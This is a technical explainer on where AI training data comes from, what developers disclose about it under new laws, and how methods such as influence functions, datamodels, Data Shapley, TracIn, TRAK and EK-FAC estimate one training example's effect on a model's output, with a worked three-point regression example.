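Pretraining used over 90 percent of the computing power that went into developing Ai2's Olmo 3 base model, but the model was then trained on other kinds of data. Midtraining came next, a shorter stage of 100 billion tokens chosen to improve mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Here Ai2 did include instructions with answers, as well as written-out reasoning from other models. The model then trained on 50 or 100 billion tokens of data with long documents. Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro* describes the same sequence of stages for five smaller models released on 30 November 2026. Each had 100 billion tokens of midtraining and another 100 billion of long-document training. For the smallest, which had 423 billion tokens of pretraining, the two later stages made up almost a third of the total.

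Post-training adds demonstrations, which are written instructions with answers, and several other kinds of data. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons step by step, Ai2 relied heavily on synthetic text, which other models produced. It then trained the model on pairs of responses to favour the better one in each pair. Last, it used reinforcement learning on tasks in mathematics, coding, following instructions and general chat.

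These layers look more like labelled datasets, since each item has a stated task and often a right answer. Their provenance is not always better, though. Synthetic text comes from a particular model on a particular day, but that model learned from a corpus of its own. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, warns that this adds a second layer of unknown sources, and that a model may pass on biases, or proprietary material that its developer included by accident. Someone who traces an answer to a synthetic example might then have to trace the training data of the model that wrote it.

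In reinforcement learning, the stored dataset contains tasks and a way to score the results, while the model generates the text that is scored during training. A mathematics task might consist of a problem and its numerical solution. The model's attempts determine how its parameters change, but they exist afterwards only if the developer saved them.

Publishing every layer also lets researchers separate the layers' effects. Ai2 trained a version of its model with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, and removed from the reinforcement learning tasks anything that overlapped with the earlier training data, so that improvements could not come from problems the model had already seen. Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open work on this kind of reinforcement learning had started from models whose earlier training data were secret, so nobody could rule out this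 explanation for its results.

### What auditors have found

Knowing how a corpus was built does not reveal what is in it. A person would need about a hundred years to look at every web document in the Dolma 3 mixture, at one per second without sleeping. Auditors therefore use computers to search and count, and read only samples.

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) published some of the first documentation of C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, after developers had already adopted the corpus. They found a significant amount of text from unexpected sources, including patents and US military websites. They also found machine-written text, such as the output of translation programs. C4 predates modern chatbots, so machine-written text was entering web corpora before developers began to add it on purpose. The corpus also contained examples from benchmarks, so a model trained on C4 may have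 seen some of the questions later used to test it.

Dodge and colleagues also examined the text that C4's filters had removed. C4's makers had excluded pages containing words from a blocklist to keep out offensive material, and this filter disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. An audit of the finished corpus alone could have shown that such text was scarce, but not why. If a model's outputs about a group are poor because a filter removed relevant pages, searching the remaining training data won't reveal the cause.

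*What's In My Big Data?* (2023) extended this work to ten corpora, including C4, using sixteen automatic analyses of duplicates, toxic language, personal information and other features. About half the documents in RedPajama, an open text corpus, and in LAION-2B-en, a collection of images with English captions, were duplicates. Well-known tests of language understanding, including the Winograd Schema Challenge, had also leaked into the corpora. Duplicates make it harder to measure a document's influence, because deleting one copy changes little if another remains. But they are among the easier problems to fix, as Ai2's three rounds of duplicate removal suggest.

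Poor provenance, including missing or wrong licence information, also affects collections that are smaller and tidier than a web corpus. The Data Provenance Initiative audited more than 1,800 text datasets, mainly ones that developers use for fine-tuning, MIT News reported. More than 70 percent lacked some licensing information on the sites that host them, and about half had licensing information with errors in it. The datasets were curated and mostly labelled, but many had become separated from their terms of use as they were copied from one site and collection to another.

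### What developers of closed models disclose

Audits of this kind require access to the corpus, and the developers of the strongest models do not publish theirs. Outsiders depend on what the companies choose to disclose or are legally required to disclose.

When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card, also called a model card, describing the model's abilities and safety tests. Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 says their training data combined material from the public web, datasets, some of them private, and data generated by other models. Anthropic also says it removed duplicates and filtered the data with classifiers. This confirms that a frontier corpus goes through the same kinds of steps as Dolma 3, but the card gives no quantities. OpenAI and Google were no more forthcoming in late 2025. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025)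 describes what they published about the training data of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 as very brief.

Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models (CRFM) scores such disclosures on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (December 2025) reports that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and that training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The low score for training data is a more solid finding than the drop in the average, which overstates how much companies changed because Stanford CRFM made several indicators stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including DeepSeek and xAI. The models it examined, such as OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5, have since been replaced.

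### Disclosure laws

Two laws now require companies to disclose more about their training data. One, the European Union's AI Act, obliges providers of general-purpose models to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, using an official template. The duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and the EU gained the power to enforce it on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

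The summaries do contain facts that the system cards leave out. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text and more than a billion images, the highest ranges on the form. It names Common Crawl as a source, along with Anthropic's own crawler, ClaudeBot, which collected pages from March 2024 to July 2026. Other sources include licensed datasets, physical texts, chats from users who allowed it, and synthetic data from Anthropic models that are not on the market.

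The template also calls for the most relevant domain names crawled. Anthropic lists kinds of site, such as technical documentation and mathematics sites, and domain endings such as .com and .org, but names no websites. Someone who suspected that a particular forum had shaped one of Claude's answers could not tell from this whether the forum was in the corpus.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers that model and all later releases in its lifecycle. If two releases behaved differently, a reader could not tell from this shared summary whether the data had changed.

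The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin has tried to grade all the summaries. By the start of December 2026, its *GPAI Training Transparency* had listed 80 summaries, plus 46 models that the lab thought needed one but for which it could find none. The lab grades each summary for transparency and usefulness, using a method described in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026). GPT-6 Astra received C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, Claude Opus 5 C and D+, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro C+ and C. Two models from the French developer Pleias received A+ on both counts, and the Swiss open model Apertus scored almost as well. The grades reflect the lab's own reading of the law, which the companies may dispute, but they show that a developer can fill in the same form much more fully.

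AI Accountability Lab complains in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) that most companies name Common Crawl without saying which snapshots they used. Knowing the snapshots would help with tracing, because anyone could then look up which pages were candidates for training. It would not show which of those pages a model was trained on, because developers may filter out most of them. Ai2, for example, discarded at least 79 of every 80 documents it started with. An outsider would also need the filters or, better still, a list of the documents that passed them.

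California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers of generative AI to provide a "high-level summary" of their training data under twelve headings, including the sources of the data, any personal information or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned the data. Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026) notes that the law also covers companies that substantially modify someone else's model, and that enforcement might come through the state's unfair competition law. xAI challenged the act, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets and compels speech. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, and the company has appealed.

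Early disclosures give little detail. Orr describes OpenAI's Californian disclosure as a list of broad types: public internet sources, licensed datasets, synthetic data, and data from users and human labellers. Orr also argues that fuller lists of contents would not be enough, because they would not explain why a developer chose some data and rejected the rest, and because companies tidy up their account of those choices when they document them afterwards. The C4 blocklist supports the point about rejected data, since its effect became visible only when researchers compared the rule with the text it had removed. But anyone trying to trace an output needs to know the contents first. Ai2 publishes both the contents and the reasons for its choices, including why it kept questions and answers out of pretraining. This makes Olmo 3 one of the few recent models for which outsiders can use the actual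 training data to test methods of measuring influence.

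## How the influence of one training example is defined and measured

Removing a training example, retraining the model and comparing the results gives what researchers call leave-one-out influence. Let θ̂ be the parameters after training on all n examples, and θ̂₋ᵢ the parameters after training on all of them except example i. Let q be a number that measures the query, the output whose origins an investigator wants to find. It could be the loss on one test photograph, or one applicant's predicted probability of default. The effect of removing example i is

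q(θ̂₋ᵢ) − q(θ̂)

This measure takes a lot of computation. It can also miss the influence of duplicated examples, as Garima, Liu and colleagues note in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (2020). Randomness in training can hide the effect of removing one example. A neural network usually starts from random parameters and is trained on the examples in random order, so two models trained on identical data differ. Many researchers therefore define influence as an average over many training runs.

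### Deriving the influence function

Influence functions estimate, without retraining the model, the effect of removing a training example. They do this by calculating how the best-fitting parameters change when the example's weight changes by a tiny amount. The statistician Frank Hampel proposed them in 1974, according to *Importance of training data points* (Rohit and Laird, 2024). Koh and Liang applied them to modern machine learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

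Write the average training loss as R(θ) = (1/n) · Σ ℓ(zⱼ, θ). Training ends at θ̂, where R is lowest, so the gradient there is zero: ∇R(θ̂) = 0. Now give one example z a small extra weight ε. The new best parameters, θ̂ + Δ, minimise R(θ) + ε · ℓ(z, θ), so the gradient of that sum must be zero at the new point:

∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε · ∇ℓ(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0

Because Δ is small, each gradient is close to its old value plus its rate of change times Δ. The rate of change of ∇R is the Hessian, H, a table of the second derivatives of R. This gives

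∇R(θ̂) + H · Δ + ε · ∇ℓ(z, θ̂) + ε · ∇²ℓ(z, θ̂) · Δ ≈ 0

The first term is zero. The last contains the product of two small quantities, ε and Δ, so the derivation drops it. Solving for Δ leaves

Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

A small movement Δ in the parameters changes the query by about ∇q(θ̂) · Δ. Dividing by ε gives the influence function:

I(z, q) = −∇q(θ̂)ᵀ · H⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θ̂)

This is the negative of the query's gradient, times the inverse Hessian, times the example's gradient. It is the rate at which the query changes as the weight of z increases. Removing z means setting ε to −1/n, so the predicted effect of removal is −I(z, q)/n.

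The example's gradient, ∇ℓ(z, θ̂), is close to zero when the model fits the example well and large when the model fits it badly, which is why outliers can have a large influence.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the other training examples. If many of them constrain the parameters in some direction, the average loss rises steeply in that direction, and one example can move the parameters only slightly. If few do, the same gradient moves them much further. Koh and Liang describe this factor as the "resistance" of the other training points. They tested its effect on a model that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. When they left the inverse Hessian out of the calculation, every 7 in the training data appeared to help the model recognise a particular test image of a 7, but including it showed that many of those 7s were harmful.

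The query's gradient, ∇q(θ̂), converts the movement of the parameters into a change in the output. An example can move the parameters a great deal without affecting a given query if the query does not depend on the parameters that moved.

The derivation assumes that training has reached the lowest point of the loss and that the loss curves upwards in every direction around it. Logistic regression, the standard statistical model for yes-or-no outcomes, can meet both conditions, but neural networks generally do not.

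### A worked example

Suppose the training data are three points, (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 6), and the model is a line through the origin, y = θx. The loss on each point is half the squared error, ½(θx − y)². The slope that minimizes the total loss is Σxy / Σx² = 23/14, or about 1.643. The first two points lie exactly on a line with slope 1, so removing the third changes θ by about −0.643.

The influence function needs the third point's gradient, which is x(θx − y) = 3 × (3 × 23/14 − 6) = −45/14. The Hessian of the average loss is Σx²/3 = 14/3. The predicted effect of removal is therefore

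(1/3) · (3/14) · (−45/14) = −45/196 ≈ −0.230

This has the right sign but is far too small. If the query is the model's prediction at x = 4, the query's gradient is 4. The formula then estimates that the prediction falls by 0.918, but it actually falls by 2.571, from 6.571 to 4.

The gap comes from the term that the derivation dropped. The third point contributes 9 of the 14 units in Σx², so removing it leaves a total of only 5. The influence function still divides by 14, as if the remaining points resisted as strongly as all three had. Dividing by 5 gives −0.643, the exact answer. The share of the total that a point contributes, here 9/14, is its leverage h, and the influence function is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − h), or 2.8. (It is a coincidence that the leverage and the size of the true change are both 9/14.) The same correction works for the other two points:

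| Point removed | Leverage h | Change predicted by the influence function | Prediction × 1/(1 − h) | Actual change in θ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1/14 | +0.046 | +0.049 | +0.049 |
| (2, 2) | 4/14 | +0.184 | +0.257 | +0.257 |
| (3, 6) | 9/14 | −0.230 | −0.643 | −0.643 |

The three leverages add up to 1 because leverages in linear regression always add up to the number of parameters, and this model has one. The average leverage is therefore d/n for d parameters and n examples. A bank that fits 20 parameters to 10,000 loans can usually ignore the correction, but it matters much more when a model has about as many parameters as examples.

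Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025), in *Rescaled Influence Functions*, propose making this correction for every example and adding up the corrected estimates to predict the effect of removing a group. They tested the method with logistic regression on labelled images, emails and sounds, removing between 0.1 and 5 percent of the training examples and refitting the model each time. One dataset had fewer examples (1,800 photographs of dogs and fish) than numerical features per example (2,048). In nearly every case the corrected predictions were close to the actual changes, while those from the ordinary influence function were usually too small.

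The correction also explains why ordinary influence scores often rank examples well despite getting the sizes wrong. If all the examples have similar leverage, the scores are too small by about the same factor. But on photographs of cats and dogs, the ordinary scores also got the order of the removed groups wrong. The corrected method still requires the inverse Hessian. The experiments used features from networks that were already trained, so they did not test how well the method works when the network itself is retrained.

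The step from 14 to 5, which divides by the curvature of the remaining data, is called a Newton step, after Newton's method for finding a function's lowest point. For squared error, one Newton step gives the exact answer. Rubinstein and Hopkins's *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) analyses logistic regression on idealised random data. In that setting, when one example is removed, the Newton step's error is on the order of d/n², ignoring logarithmic factors, and the influence function's error is about √d times larger. The Newton step is rarely practical at scale because it needs a new inverse Hessian for each set of removed examples, whereas the influence function uses the same one for all of them.

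Even a single inverse is difficult to compute, because the Hessian has an entry for every pair of parameters. Koh and Liang avoided writing out the Hessian by approximating the product of its inverse and each query's gradient, then multiplying the result by each training example's gradient. They checked the predictions by retraining a logistic regression model on 55,000 handwritten digits. The actual changes closely matched the predictions for the 500 examples with the largest predicted effects. The correlation between predicted and actual changes was 0.86 on a small neural network with 2,616 parameters, but that test was easier because they continued training from the finished parameters after removing each example instead of starting again. Rohit and Laird report that the predictions often match retraining poorly in deeper networks.

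### Training many models on random subsets

Retraining becomes more efficient if each new model provides information about every example. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, trained each of their models on a random 70 percent of the data. Any given example was therefore in the training set of about 70 percent of the models and missing from the rest. They estimated the influence of training example i on test example j by comparing the two groups:

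influence(i, j) = Pr(correct on j | i included) − Pr(correct on j | i left out)

If i and j are the same example, this measures memorisation, which is how much better the model does on an example because it trained on it. Estimating ordinary leave-one-out values for a dataset of 50,000 examples would take millions of training runs, but Feldman and Zhang used only 4,000 models for the small photographs of CIFAR-100 and 2,000 for ImageNet.

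Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, extended this approach by fitting a formula to the results. They trained 300,000 models on random halves of the ten-class CIFAR-10. For each test image they recorded the margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong one. They then used regression to find a weight wᵢ for each training image, choosing the weights to

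minimise (1/m) · Σₖ (Σᵢ wᵢ · 1[i in Sₖ] − q(Sₖ))² + λ · Σᵢ |wᵢ|

Here m is the number of models, Sₖ is the subset used to train model k, and q(Sₖ) is that model's margin. The indicator 1[i in Sₖ] is 1 if image i was in the subset and 0 otherwise. The last term, with strength λ, pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that most training images are irrelevant to any one prediction. The fitted formula is called a datamodel. On new random subsets, datamodel predictions had a correlation above 0.99 with the average margins of models that the researchers actually trained, so the effects of individual examples very nearly add up in this setting.

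The method was practical because each model took only 17 seconds to train. A machine with eight graphics processors could train 40,000 models a day, so it would need about a week to train all 300,000.

Data Shapley also compares training subsets, but its purpose is to divide credit fairly. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, adapted it from a rule in game theory for sharing a reward among players who cooperate. They required that an example which never changes a model's performance gets a value of zero, that two examples which always contribute equally get equal values, and that values for separate performance measures add up. Only one formula, up to a constant multiple, satisfies these conditions:

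φᵢ = (1/n) · Σ [V(S ∪ {i}) − V(S)] / C(n−1, |S|)

The sum runs over every subset S that does not contain example i. V(S) is the performance of a model trained on S, and C(n−1, |S|) is the number of such subsets of size |S|. Suppose a model recognises a rare breed of dog only if its training set contains at least one of two identical photographs, and V is 1 if it recognises the breed and 0 if it does not. Leave-one-out gives both photographs a value of zero, because removing one still leaves the other. Data Shapley gives each a value of ½.

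The number of subsets doubles with every extra example, so Ghorbani and Zou estimate the sum by sampling. They put the examples in random order, add them one at a time, retrain after each addition, and record how much the model improves. They stop once further examples barely change the model's performance, then repeat with a new order.

The same calculation can value whole sources of data. Using records from 22 British health centres, researchers found that Nottingham's data had a clearly negative value for a model that predicted colon cancer. Age was the strongest predictor in the whole population, but healthy and diagnosed patients in the Nottingham records did not differ significantly in age. The researchers suggest this is the likely reason, which they could identify because the table included age and recorded which centre each row came from.

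### Tracing each training step

Another method, TracIn, leaves the training data unchanged and tracks changes in loss during training. Garima and colleagues start from an idealised case in which each training step uses one example. They define the influence of training example z on query example z′ as the total fall in the loss on z′ across all the steps that train on z. The sum of these influences over all training examples equals the fall in the loss on z′ between the start and end of training.

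Measuring the query's loss before and after every step is impractical, so they estimate the change from gradients. When the parameters take a step of size η along the downhill gradient of z, the loss on z′ falls by about η times the dot product of the two gradients. Practical TracIn adds up this quantity at k checkpoints, which are copies of the parameters saved during training:

TracIn(z, z′) = Σₖ ηₖ · ∇ℓ(θₖ, z) · ∇ℓ(θₖ, z′)

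If the gradients point in similar directions, training on z also reduces the loss on z′, and the score is positive. Garima and colleagues call an example with a positive score a proponent and one with a negative score an opponent. In a test on handwritten digits, gradient estimates for single steps had a correlation of 0.978 with the actual changes in loss. Using gradients from only a few checkpoints adds a further approximation, which can make the estimates less accurate (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

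TracIn needs no Hessian and does not assume that training reached the lowest loss. It also assigns influence to duplicates, since each copy reduces the loss when the model trains on it. However, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) explains that TracIn tracks changes over time, whereas the other approaches consider changes to the training set. An example that lowered the query's loss early in training can therefore have a high TracIn score even if removing it would make no difference, because other examples would have lowered the loss anyway.

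### Testing the methods

Since these methods estimate different things, *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) advises researchers to distinguish the quantity they want to estimate from the approximation they use. For methods meant to predict what would happen with different training data, Park, Georgiev and colleagues (2023) proposed a direct test in *TRAK*, the linear datamodeling score (LDS).

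To calculate it, a researcher draws m random subsets of the training data, all the same size, trains a model on each, and records the query. The method under test has given each training example a score τᵢ, where a positive score means that including the example should raise q. The prediction for a subset is the sum of its examples' scores. The LDS is the rank correlation ρ between the actual results and the predictions:

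LDS = ρ( [q(S₁), …, q(Sₘ)], [Σ τᵢ over S₁, …, Σ τᵢ over Sₘ] )

A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and a score of 0 means it did no better than chance. Researchers average the score over many queries. Park and colleagues found that 100 to 500 retrained models are usually enough.

The LDS compares only rankings, so it doesn't detect errors in the size of predicted effects. In the three-point example, the influence function ranks the three possible pairs of points correctly, so it would score a perfect 1 on them even though its estimate of the largest effect is off by a factor of 2.8. Such errors are acceptable for finding the most important examples, but not for predicting whether a loan decision would have changed.

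Random variation between training runs makes the scores harder to interpret. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) reports LDS values on CIFAR-10 that differ substantially between random seeds. The paper leaves open whether the LDS is unreliable or influence functions fail to capture the real effects. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) takes the milder view that "leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy". On that view, the LDS measures how well a method ranks examples by their average influence over many runs, and one retrained model is a poor guide to that average. *f-INE* (2025) accounts for the variation by defining an example's influence as how easily one can distinguish the results of runs that included it from those of runs that did not.

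Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, instead removed the variation between training runs by fixing the starting parameters and the order of the data, so that the result depends only on the weight given to each example. They then worked backwards through the training run to calculate exactly how a small change in each weight would have affected the final output. This is still an influence function in the sense of a first-order estimate, but it needs no Hessian and no assumption that training reached a minimum. When they removed random 1 percent portions of CIFAR-10 and retrained, MAGIC's LDS was 0.96, compared with about 0.25 for the best earlier methods. The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, because the earlier methods estimate average behaviour over many runs rather than the behaviour of one model. Even so, an LDS of 0.96 means that researchers can predict the effect of removing labelled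 examples very well for a network of this size.

MAGIC works only if small changes to the weights have smooth effects, and many standard training recipes don't meet this condition without adjustment. *MathaMAGICal* (2026) likewise finds that whether the results are valid depends on the recipe. MAGIC also needs a separate backward pass through all of training for every query. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) aims to reduce this computation by estimating influence scores for many queries from a limited number of passes.

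Park and colleagues' method, TRAK, approximates a neural network by a logistic regression on compressed gradients. In their tests, it was as accurate as datamodels but took 100 to 1,000 times less computation. *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (2026) analyses the approximations mathematically. Treating the network as linear causes substantial error, but the resulting estimates still separate highly influential examples from unimportant ones. Compressing the gradients too much can destroy that separation.

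### What the methods found in labelled data

Koh and Liang used influence functions to compare two image classifiers trained on the same 1,800 photographs of dogs and fish. Both correctly labelled a test picture of a clownfish. For the simpler classifier, the helpful training images were mostly fish whose pixels resembled the test picture, and dogs with similar pixels were harmful. The other classifier used features from a large neural network, and its most helpful images shared the distinctive look of a clownfish. Some photographs of dogs also helped it recognise the fish. Accuracy alone would not have revealed that the two models reached the same answer for different reasons.

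Koh and Liang's hospital example is closer to the loan table. They trained a logistic regression to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would soon return to hospital. The data included 24 children under ten, three of whom had returned. They deliberately deleted 20 of the children who had not, so that three of the remaining four had returned, and the model then made wrong predictions for many children in the test set. Influence scores revealed the cause, but the model's parameters did not, because 14 of the 127 features had larger coefficients than the one for being a child. For one misclassified child, the four remaining children were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patient. The three who had returned pushed the prediction in the wrong direction, while the fourth pushed it in the right one.

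Feldman and Zhang studied why neural networks memorise unusual examples. About 32 percent of ImageNet's training images had a memorisation estimate of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6 points. Some memorised images were outliers or had wrong labels, but others were the only training examples of a rare kind.

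To find the second group, they looked for pairs in which a memorised training image raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 pairs in CIFAR-100 and 1,641 in ImageNet. The ImageNet pairs involved 1,462 test images, and for 1,298 of them only one training image had an effect this large. In CIFAR-100, removing all the training images in such pairs reduced accuracy on the affected test images from 72 to 45 percent. They found only 35 pairs in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, probably because the digits vary less and there are more examples of each.

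Most of the pairs made sense on inspection. When the influence was above 0.4, the two pictures were almost always near duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. The weaker pairs, more than 80 percent of the total, were usually different photographs that looked very similar.

Labels make these results easy to read, because an investigator can see each picture, its class and any error at a glance. The calculation also depends on labels. A model can be "correct on j" only if j has a right answer, and labels let Feldman and Zhang limit their search to pairs within a class. This limit reduced noise, but it also made the results look tidier by excluding influence between classes, such as a dog image helping a model recognise a fish, which Koh and Liang found.

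A visible resemblance between a training image and a test image doesn't prove that their influence score is right, because images can look alike without one influencing the model's output on the other. But a lack of resemblance can be a sign that the scores are wrong. Feldman and Zhang tried retraining only the last layer of the network, which was 720 times faster than full retraining. This method found just 38 training images with a memorisation estimate above 0.25, compared with 18,099 from full retraining, and most of its high-influence pairs had no visible similarity.

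Ilyas and colleagues tested their scores more directly by using them to choose training images to remove or relabel. For half of the test images in CIFAR-10, removing fewer than 200 training images, 0.4 percent of the total, was enough to make models give a wrong answer. Relabeling just 35 had the same effect. An investigator can therefore often trace a prediction on such a dataset to a set of photographs small enough to look through in a few minutes.

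All these methods can also help find wrong labels. A mislabelled example usually conflicts with the rest of the data, so the model fits it largely by memorising it, and the example strongly influences its own loss. Koh and Liang flipped the labels of 10 percent of the emails in a spam dataset, then checked emails in order of this self-influence. They found the flipped labels faster than by checking the emails with the highest loss first. When Garima and colleagues changed 10 percent of the labels in CIFAR-10, the top fifth of TracIn's ranking contained more than 80 percent of the errors, compared with less than half for the influence function they tested. In similar experiments by Ghorbani and Zou, mislabelled examples had some of the lowest Data Shapley values, while leave-one-out was little better than checking at random on two of three models.

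Artificial errors are convenient because researchers know where they are, but real mistakes may be less obvious. Results also depend on the type of data. *Detecting labeling bias using influence functions* (2026) reports finding more than 90 percent of mislabelled MNIST digits while wrongly flagging fewer than 1 percent of the correct ones. On CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, mislabelled images still had higher scores on average, but the scores of correct and incorrect images overlapped much more. Flagged X-rays are also harder to check than flagged digits because they need a radiologist.

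## Estimating influence in large language models, and checking it by retraining

Influence functions don't require labels. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) point out in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* that the same algorithms work whether an example is an input with its answer or a stretch of ordinary text. The obstacles to using them on a large language model are its size, the size of its corpus and the way developers train it.

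The Hessian has a row and a column for every parameter. For a model with 52 billion parameters, the largest that Grosse and colleagues studied, it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries and take up nearly 11 billion terabytes at four bytes per entry. Koh and Liang's iterative approximation avoids building the full matrix, but it can take thousands of steps, each needing at least as much computation as a gradient, and it must be rerun for every query.

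The formula also needs a gradient for every training example. Calculating one for each sequence in a pretraining corpus would take about as much computing as pretraining itself, which cost millions of dollars in 2023. A simple search would repeat the whole calculation for each new query.

The third obstacle is that pretraining stops before the loss reaches a minimum, because more training is expensive and can make a model fit its training data too closely and do worse on new data. Large models also have many equally good parameter settings, so there is no single best setting to follow as an example's weight changes. The loss may be flat in some directions and curve downwards in others, which leaves the Hessian with no inverse or with one that gives misleading results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* concludes that the original formula performs poorly in practice.

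### Damping and a changed question

Applying the inverse Hessian to a gradient divides each component of the gradient by the curvature in that direction. If the curvature is 0.001, that component becomes 1,000 times larger. Damping limits this by adding a small positive number, λ, to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 0.1, the multiplier falls from 1,000 to about 10.

Negative curvature needs a different remedy, because dividing by a negative number reverses the sign of the result. Researchers replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix:

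G = average of Jᵀ · C · J

J records how much each of the model's outputs changes with each parameter, and C is the curvature of the loss as a function of those outputs. The matrix treats the outputs as if they changed in a straight line with the parameters, so it ignores the curvature of the network itself. With cross-entropy loss, C is never negative in any direction, and therefore neither is G. The influence function becomes

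I(z, q) = −∇q(θˢ)ᵀ · (G + λ · Id)⁻¹ · ∇ℓ(z, θˢ)

where θˢ stands for the parameters at which training stopped, and Id is the identity matrix, which has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere.

These changes make the formula usable, but its results often differ from those of retraining without the example. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the difference to five sources:

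| Source | How the formula differs from retraining |
|---|---|
| Warm start | Retraining begins from random parameters, but the formula begins from the finished model |
| Proximity | Damping penalises movement away from the finished parameters |
| Non-convergence | Retraining to a minimum adds the effect of extra training |
| Linearisation | The formula extrapolates in a straight line |
| Solver | The calculation of the inverse is itself approximate |

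Bae and colleagues measured these differences in tasks that ranged from regression to image classification and language modelling. Warm start, proximity and non-convergence accounted for most of the disagreement. For most networks, the linearisation and solver errors were at least ten times smaller. The formula was therefore giving a fairly accurate answer to a different question, which they named the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It is the parameter setting θ that minimises

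(1/n) · Σ D(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θˢ)) + ε · ℓ(z, θ) + (λ/2) · ‖θ − θˢ‖²

The first term keeps the model's outputs f on every training example close to what they were. It measures the change with the Bregman divergence D, which for squared error is half the squared distance between the old and new predictions. The middle term gives example z an extra weight ε, or removes it if ε is −1/n. The last term keeps the parameters close to those of the finished model. The PBRF therefore describes how the finished model would change if it had to fit one example more or less closely while otherwise staying as it is. *Steering by Influence* (2026) describes the damped Gauss-Newton formula as giving the exact influence for this problem, rather than a rough answer to the original one.

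The two questions can have different answers, as the three-point line from the leave-one-out example shows. Its best slope is 1.643, but suppose training stopped early, at 1.2. Leaving out the point (1, 1) and training to the minimum gives a slope of 1.692, an increase of 0.492. Of that increase, 0.443 would have happened if training had continued with all three points, and only 0.049 comes from removing the point. The PBRF, without damping, gives a change of 0.015. This excludes the effect of further training, and is smaller than 0.049 because the line with slope 1.2 passes closer to (1, 1) than the best line does.

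Bae and colleagues argue that influence functions can be more useful than retraining in such cases, since the effect of extra training is only a nuisance. This is reasonable when searching for mislabelled examples, but less helpful when asking whether a model would have given an answer if it had never seen a certain document, because that question is about a different training run. Grosse and colleagues expect the PBRF to miss events such as the formation of complex circuits, which are groups of connected units that carry out a task together.

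### How EK-FAC approximates the curvature

For a language model, even the Gauss-Newton matrix is far too large to write out. Grosse and colleagues approximated it with EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which takes three steps.

It begins by ignoring interactions between layers, which leaves one block of the matrix for each layer. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block still has 10¹² entries.

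The next step uses the fact that the gradient for each weight is a product of two numbers: the activity of the input it comes from and the gradient at the output it leads to. If these vary independently, two much smaller tables are enough to reconstruct the block. One, A, records how the inputs vary together, and the other, S, records how the output gradients vary together:

G(layer) ≈ A ⊗ S

The symbol ⊗ stands for the Kronecker product, which multiplies every entry of A by the whole of S. In this example A and S have a million entries each, so together they have 500,000 times fewer entries than the block.

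The independence assumption is only roughly true, so EK-FAC's last step corrects for the error. It keeps the main directions of variation that A and S imply, but measures the average squared gradient along each of them directly. Inverting the matrix is then simple. The program expresses a gradient in terms of these directions, divides each part by the average squared gradient for that direction plus λ, and converts the result back.

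The program fits A, S and the corrections once for each model, and every later query needs only matrix multiplications. Grosse and colleagues compared the resulting scores with the PBRF on small datasets and on a language model with 810 million parameters. EK-FAC was about as accurate as the step-by-step method and much faster when there were several queries. Both were more accurate than a plain dot product of gradients, which leaves out the curvature. In the language model, the training sequences with the highest dot products had no noticeable relationship to the queries. These tests support EK-FAC for calculating the PBRF, but they did not involve retraining a model without the data.

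EK-FAC does not reduce the computation needed for the training gradients. Grosse and colleagues first narrowed the candidates to the 10,000 best matches for each query using TF-IDF, a search method that gives extra weight to rare words shared by the query and a document. This can miss the most interesting cases, in which a passage influences an answer without sharing its words. As an alternative, they computed each training gradient once and compared it with dozens of queries at the same time. To fit all the queries in memory, they compressed the queries' gradients, which caused negligible error in the scores.

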